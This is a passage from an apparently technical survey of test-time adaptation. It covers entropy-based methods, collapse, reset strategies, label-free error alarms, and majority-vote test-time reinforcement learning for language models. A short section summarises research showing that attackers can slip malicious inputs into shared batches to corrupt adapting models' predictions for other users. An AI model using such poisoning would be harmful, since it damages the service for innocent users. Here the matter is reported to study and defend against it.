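ARM was meta-trained on batches that each came from one domain. When the corruption changed every 10 images, its test batches mixed all five corruptions, and it scored three points below the unadapted model. It gained two points when each corruption lasted long enough to fill whole batches. This version of ARM adapts through its statistics and minimises no loss, so the result isn't strictly an example of objective mismatch. But only the order of the corruptions differed between the streams, so the result does isolate the effect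 of unfamiliar conditions.

### More steps than meta-training covered

If the outer loop in the one-parameter example evaluated the model after two inner steps, the result would be nearly perfect and the outer loop would not change the adaptation rate. The evaluation would miss the third step, which is the first to do harm.

Wu and colleagues respond by meta-training over whole sequences. Their inner loop goes through 15 images, five from each of three domains, and takes a step on the rotation-prediction loss after each image without resetting. The outer loop measures the final model's error on 15 new labelled images from the same domains and 20 more from other domains. Training requires differentiating through all 15 steps and labelled images from many domains (56 here).

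The test-time steps add 1.3 to 1.6 points to this model's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues instead trained it with a single inner step on all 15 images together, it reached about 68% on the same streams, roughly the same as with no adaptation. Most of the advantage therefore comes from training on sequences, although some comes from a better starting model.

The test streams contained thousands of images, so the model took hundreds of times as many steps as in training, apparently without collapsing. Accuracy was highest at the small adaptation rate used at the end of meta-training, and a much larger rate severely reduced it. This is encouraging but limited evidence that a model can keep adapting for more steps than it was meta-trained for, since it comes from one study with small networks.

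The same experiments are also relevant to ARM's practice of adapting and scoring on the same batch. Accuracy was 50.2% when the outer loop reused the inner loop's 15 images, 70.5% when it used 15 fresh images from the same domains, and 71.4% when it used the 20 images from other domains. This inner loop uses no labels, so the result is evidence against the argument that an unlabelled inner step makes separate outer-loop data unnecessary.

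### Learning from earlier mistakes

Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and in online adaptation each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. If the model predicts one class too often, it can therefore gradually assign more images from other classes to that class. In the worst case the model collapses and assigns nearly all images to a few classes.

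Batches of one image are especially risky because there are no other images to average out the error from an unusual one. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C one image at a time, resetting to the source model for each corruption. The table gives percentage accuracy with the images in random order.

| Method | Fog | Average over 15 corruptions |
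|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5 | 24.1 |
| EATA | 45.6 | 38.2 |
| SAR | 33.6 | 35.9 |
| DeYO | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| OriTTA | 59.0 | 49.6 |

EATA is an entropy method that skips some images and penalises large changes to important parameters. OriTTA is Hwang and colleagues' own method. The most severe failures occurred on fog, where recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 repeated runs, while OriTTA never collapsed. DeYO therefore carries a serious risk for anyone who gets only one run, even though its average is the second highest in the table.

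OriTTA adapts the model towards fixed targets instead of using its current confidence as the target. Before deployment, it computes an ideal position in feature space for each class from the frozen prediction head and from synthetic images that the source model classifies confidently. During adaptation, it moves an image's features towards the ideal position of the predicted class, but only if they are already close to it. An image can still pass this test when its predicted class is wrong.

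Adaptation doesn't always collapse with larger batches. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent, EATA and plain batch statistics for 256 batches of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, cycling through six corruptions without a reset, and none collapsed. In their main tests, adaptation did harm mostly under mild corruptions, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, where the source model was already about 90% accurate or better. Plain batch statistics failed in nearly the same conditions as the entropy methods, so the harm is more likely to come from noisy statistics than from minimizing entropy.

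### Skipping unreliable images

The usual first defence against self-reinforcing errors is to learn only from images with low entropy. EATA ignores images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum. It also saves computation by ignoring images whose predictions resemble those it has already learned from. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that including more high-entropy images made Tent's adaptation less effective. In Hwang and colleagues' test, EATA's average accuracy was 14 points above Tent's, though part of that difference may come from EATA's penalty on parameter changes.

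A filter can also block nearly all learning. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average, and it improved accuracy by about a point less than Tent did. They attribute this to the reliability filter, but the similarity filter is at least as likely a cause. It rejected any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, so the filter rejects every image. With 1,000 classes, the same prediction would have a similarity of 0.03, and the image would pass.

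Filtering by entropy assumes that confident predictions are usually right, so it keeps confident mistakes. The benefit of entropy minimisation may also depend less on correct predictions than this assumption suggests. Press and colleagues removed every image that the source model classified correctly and used Tent to adapt the model to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they kept all the images. This is consistent with the earlier argument that adaptation improves accuracy through the parameters that images share.

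### Resetting the model

Once a model has collapsed, it is too late for filtering, and the simplest repair is to restore the source parameters. RDumb, an entropy method, does this every 1,000 steps without needing any signal. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* that such periodic resets can outperform more sophisticated methods. However, each reset also discards useful adaptation, even if the domain hasn't changed.

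Other methods reset only when something looks wrong, so their value depends on the warning sign:

- SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), resets when the average entropy becomes very small, as it does after a collapse. Successful adaptation also lowers entropy, so the threshold has to separate the two.
- OriTTA keeps one image for each predicted class and periodically classifies them again. It resets if the model now gives too many of them the same class. A stream that really does contain a long run of one class can't trigger this directly, because the stored images still cover the other classes.
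- Doloriel and colleagues' method, SEGA, erases 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the entropy changes. It resets when the running average of this change exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It also skips the images whose entropy changes least, on the grounds that they have little to teach the model.

With a vision transformer and one image at a time, SEGA had an error of 37.1% on ImageNet-C, the lowest in its comparison. About 10% of its predictions had entropy above EATA's cut-off, compared with 20% for SAR. Doloriel and colleagues describe the link between sensitivity to erasing and collapse as a heuristic and don't claim that one causes the other. SEGA also needs extra forward passes for the erased copies of each image.

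### Forgetting and overconfidence

A model can adapt well to a new domain but lose accuracy on the old one. Tan and colleagues found that models adapted to corrupted images were consistently less accurate on ordinary images than the source model. This matters when, for example, a camera records fog in the morning and clear weather in the afternoon.

EATA counters forgetting with a penalty on distance from the source parameters $\theta_S$:

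$$L_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{S,i})^2.$$

The weight $F_i$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on parameter $i$. Important parameters stay close to their old values, while the rest can move freely. Tan and colleagues report that this prevents the loss of accuracy on the original domain. Estimating $F_i$ requires a small set of unlabelled images, ideally from that domain.

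Anchoring doesn't require knowing which predictions are right, but it relies on a good solution lying near the source model, and the strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose without labels. If we add $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ to the unlabelled loss in the one-parameter example, the minimum moves from 3 to $3/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=2$, it is at the best value, 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, it is at 2, where the supervised loss is the same as before adaptation. With $\lambda=8$, the parameter moves only a third of the way to the best value.

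Entropy minimisation also makes a model overconfident, even about images too damaged to identify. Tan and colleagues' extension of EATA replaces the entropy loss with one that reduces disagreement between the full network and randomly chosen parts of it. When they still predict different classes, the method raises the entropy of the prediction. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes a method that matches the distribution of the model's entropies to a target distribution instead of pushing every entropy as low as possible.

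### Averaging the updates

CoTTA produces pseudo-labels using a slowly moving average of the model's parameters and averages over altered copies of each image. It also restores a few randomly chosen parameters to their source values at each step. This reduces the effect of any single bad batch.

In Wu and colleagues' streams, CoTTA was slightly less accurate than Tent when the corruption changed every 10 images and only 0.7 points more accurate when it changed every 1,000, even though it classified many copies of each image. Averaging reduces random errors in the updates, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes repeatedly.

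### Alarms that need no test labels

A developer can try to detect failures instead of preventing them. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) built an alarm for a model that keeps changing and never receives labels. The alarm flags low-confidence predictions and uses their share to estimate a minimum error rate.

Some flagged predictions are correct (false flags), and some unflagged ones are wrong (missed errors). On the target data $T$,

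$$\text{error}_T=\text{flagged}_T-\text{false flags}_T+\text{missed errors}_T.$$

Only the flagged share is visible there. On labelled source data $S$, however, the developer can count false flags directly. If the false flags on the target data don't exceed those on the source data by more than the missed errors, then

$$\text{error}_T\ge\text{flagged}_T-\text{false flags}_S.$$

Suppose a model has a 20% error rate on source images and wrongly flags 8% of its predictions on them. If it flags 45% of its predictions on the target stream, its error rate there is at least 37%. The full method averages over the stream and adds a margin for sampling error. In these tests, the margin limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 20%, however long the stream runs.

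Adaptation makes the model more confident, so a fixed cut-off for "low confidence" would soon flag too few cases. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new cut-off for each adapted model by running it on 1,000 labelled source images. A simpler alarm that used the model's confidence without correction missed the rise in error in all but one of their illustrative tests.

Under severe noise, their alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tested, and it did not go off on unshifted images. It also detected a collapse they caused by setting Tent's adaptation rate too high. It failed for methods that adapt only the last layer until they replaced confidence with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class.

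The guarantee still depends on the assumption about false flags, which can be checked only with target labels. The alarm also compares current error with source error, so it doesn't show whether adaptation or the shift caused the increase. Under severe noise, a frozen model might have done even worse. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* also includes a statistical test, but Schirmer and colleagues point out that it detects changes in entropy, which may occur without a loss of accuracy.

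Press and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy from how adaptation changes its predictions. They adapt the model for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 images change predicted class, giving more weight to predictions that were confident at first. Many changes suggest that the source model fits the data poorly. Over 23 datasets, the estimate was off by an average of 5.75 percentage points, compared with about 8.2 for the next-best method. Converting the count into an accuracy requires labelled examples of other shifts, and the result is better suited to judging a dataset than to finding the step at which adaptation becomes harmful.

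### Malicious test inputs

When a model adapts to its inputs, one user's data can affect other users' predictions. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, found that an attacker who knew the model's parameters could make several adaptation methods misclassify other people's unaltered images by placing a small share of malicious inputs in a batch. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, showed that an attacker without this knowledge could still make many recent online methods collapse, and that ordinary users might cause the same failure by accident.

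In the 2023 study, the damage was reduced by starting from a model trained to resist adversarial inputs, and also by relying more on source statistics. Hoang and colleagues found in a simulation that slower updates helped somewhat. Episodic adaptation to single images avoids this kind of interference between users, but often loses some accuracy.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

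Language models can adapt to unlabelled questions in much the same way, and Niu and colleagues treat both kinds of adaptation as test-time learning. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training rewards the responses that match it, so TTRL uses agreement where Tent uses entropy.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two other methods. RENT rewards low entropy directly. The paper's own method, PC-Dr.DPO, also learns from the model's answers, but makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. Each model adapted to the test questions without the correct answers, and its score is its average accuracy over 32 responses to each question. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5,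 in billions of parameters, on mathematics questions from MATH500, which require a written answer, and from MMLU-Pro, which are multiple choice.

| Model and test | Before | RENT | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH500 | 74.0 | Collapsed | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 72.4 | Collapsed | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| 3B, MATH500 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 53.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
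| 1.5B, MATH500 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 45.3 |

Rewarding agreement improved all three models on MATH500 and the largest on MMLU-Pro as well. But it reduced the smallest model's MMLU-Pro score from 39.5% to 10.9%, about chance level for ten options. Across five models and six tests, the entropy-based RENT collapsed in 11 of 30 runs and the agreement-based TTRL in three. Agreement was thus a safer proxy than entropy, but still unreliable.

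The difference between an unlucky sample and a model that usually gives the wrong answer explains much of this. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of a small sample may still be wrong, but more votes make that less likely. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the chance that the majority is right falls from 35% with three votes to 13% with 31 and 2% with 101. Wang and colleagues prove that the error from unlucky samples shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, while the error from a model that favors the wrong answer remains. A developer can't tell which kind of error they have from the model's answers alone.

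When the majority answer is wrong, training rewards it and withholds the reward from correct answers, so the wrong answer wins by more in the next round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this failure. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

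*TRUER* (2026) describes how a wrong pseudo-label does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose four of ten responses give the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those five responses still correctly receive no reward. Wrong answers scatter less when there are only a few options, which may be one reason the smaller models failed on MMLU-Pro but improved on MATH500.

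Agreement can also keep rising after accuracy has stopped. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trains the 7B model on questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on majority votes raised agreement much faster than training on the true answers did. Agreement soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

Wang and colleagues found that a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics gradually learned to solve most of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, but only occasionally solved new ones. Much of the gain therefore comes from making a typical response match the earlier majority. A developer could get many of the same answers by taking a majority vote from the unchanged model, but would have to generate many responses to every question.

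PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 comparisons. It protects against majorities that depend on chance in sampling, but it treats a confident wrong majority as reliable. The method also guards against forgetting by storing the model's responses to questions on which they once agreed completely, and training on them again if a later majority contradicts them. These stored answers may also be wrong, but removing the safeguard lowered a Llama model's score on MATH500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

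Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes checking answers with an external tool and giving verified ones more weight in the vote. *TRUER* trains a separate model on labelled source problems to correct the rewards, concentrating on cases where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. It then freezes that model and uses it on new problems without labels. Like the outer loop in MT3 or ATP, this uses labelled source data to prepare for an unlabelled update. It will help only if the model being adapted makes similar mistakes on the new problems and the source problems.
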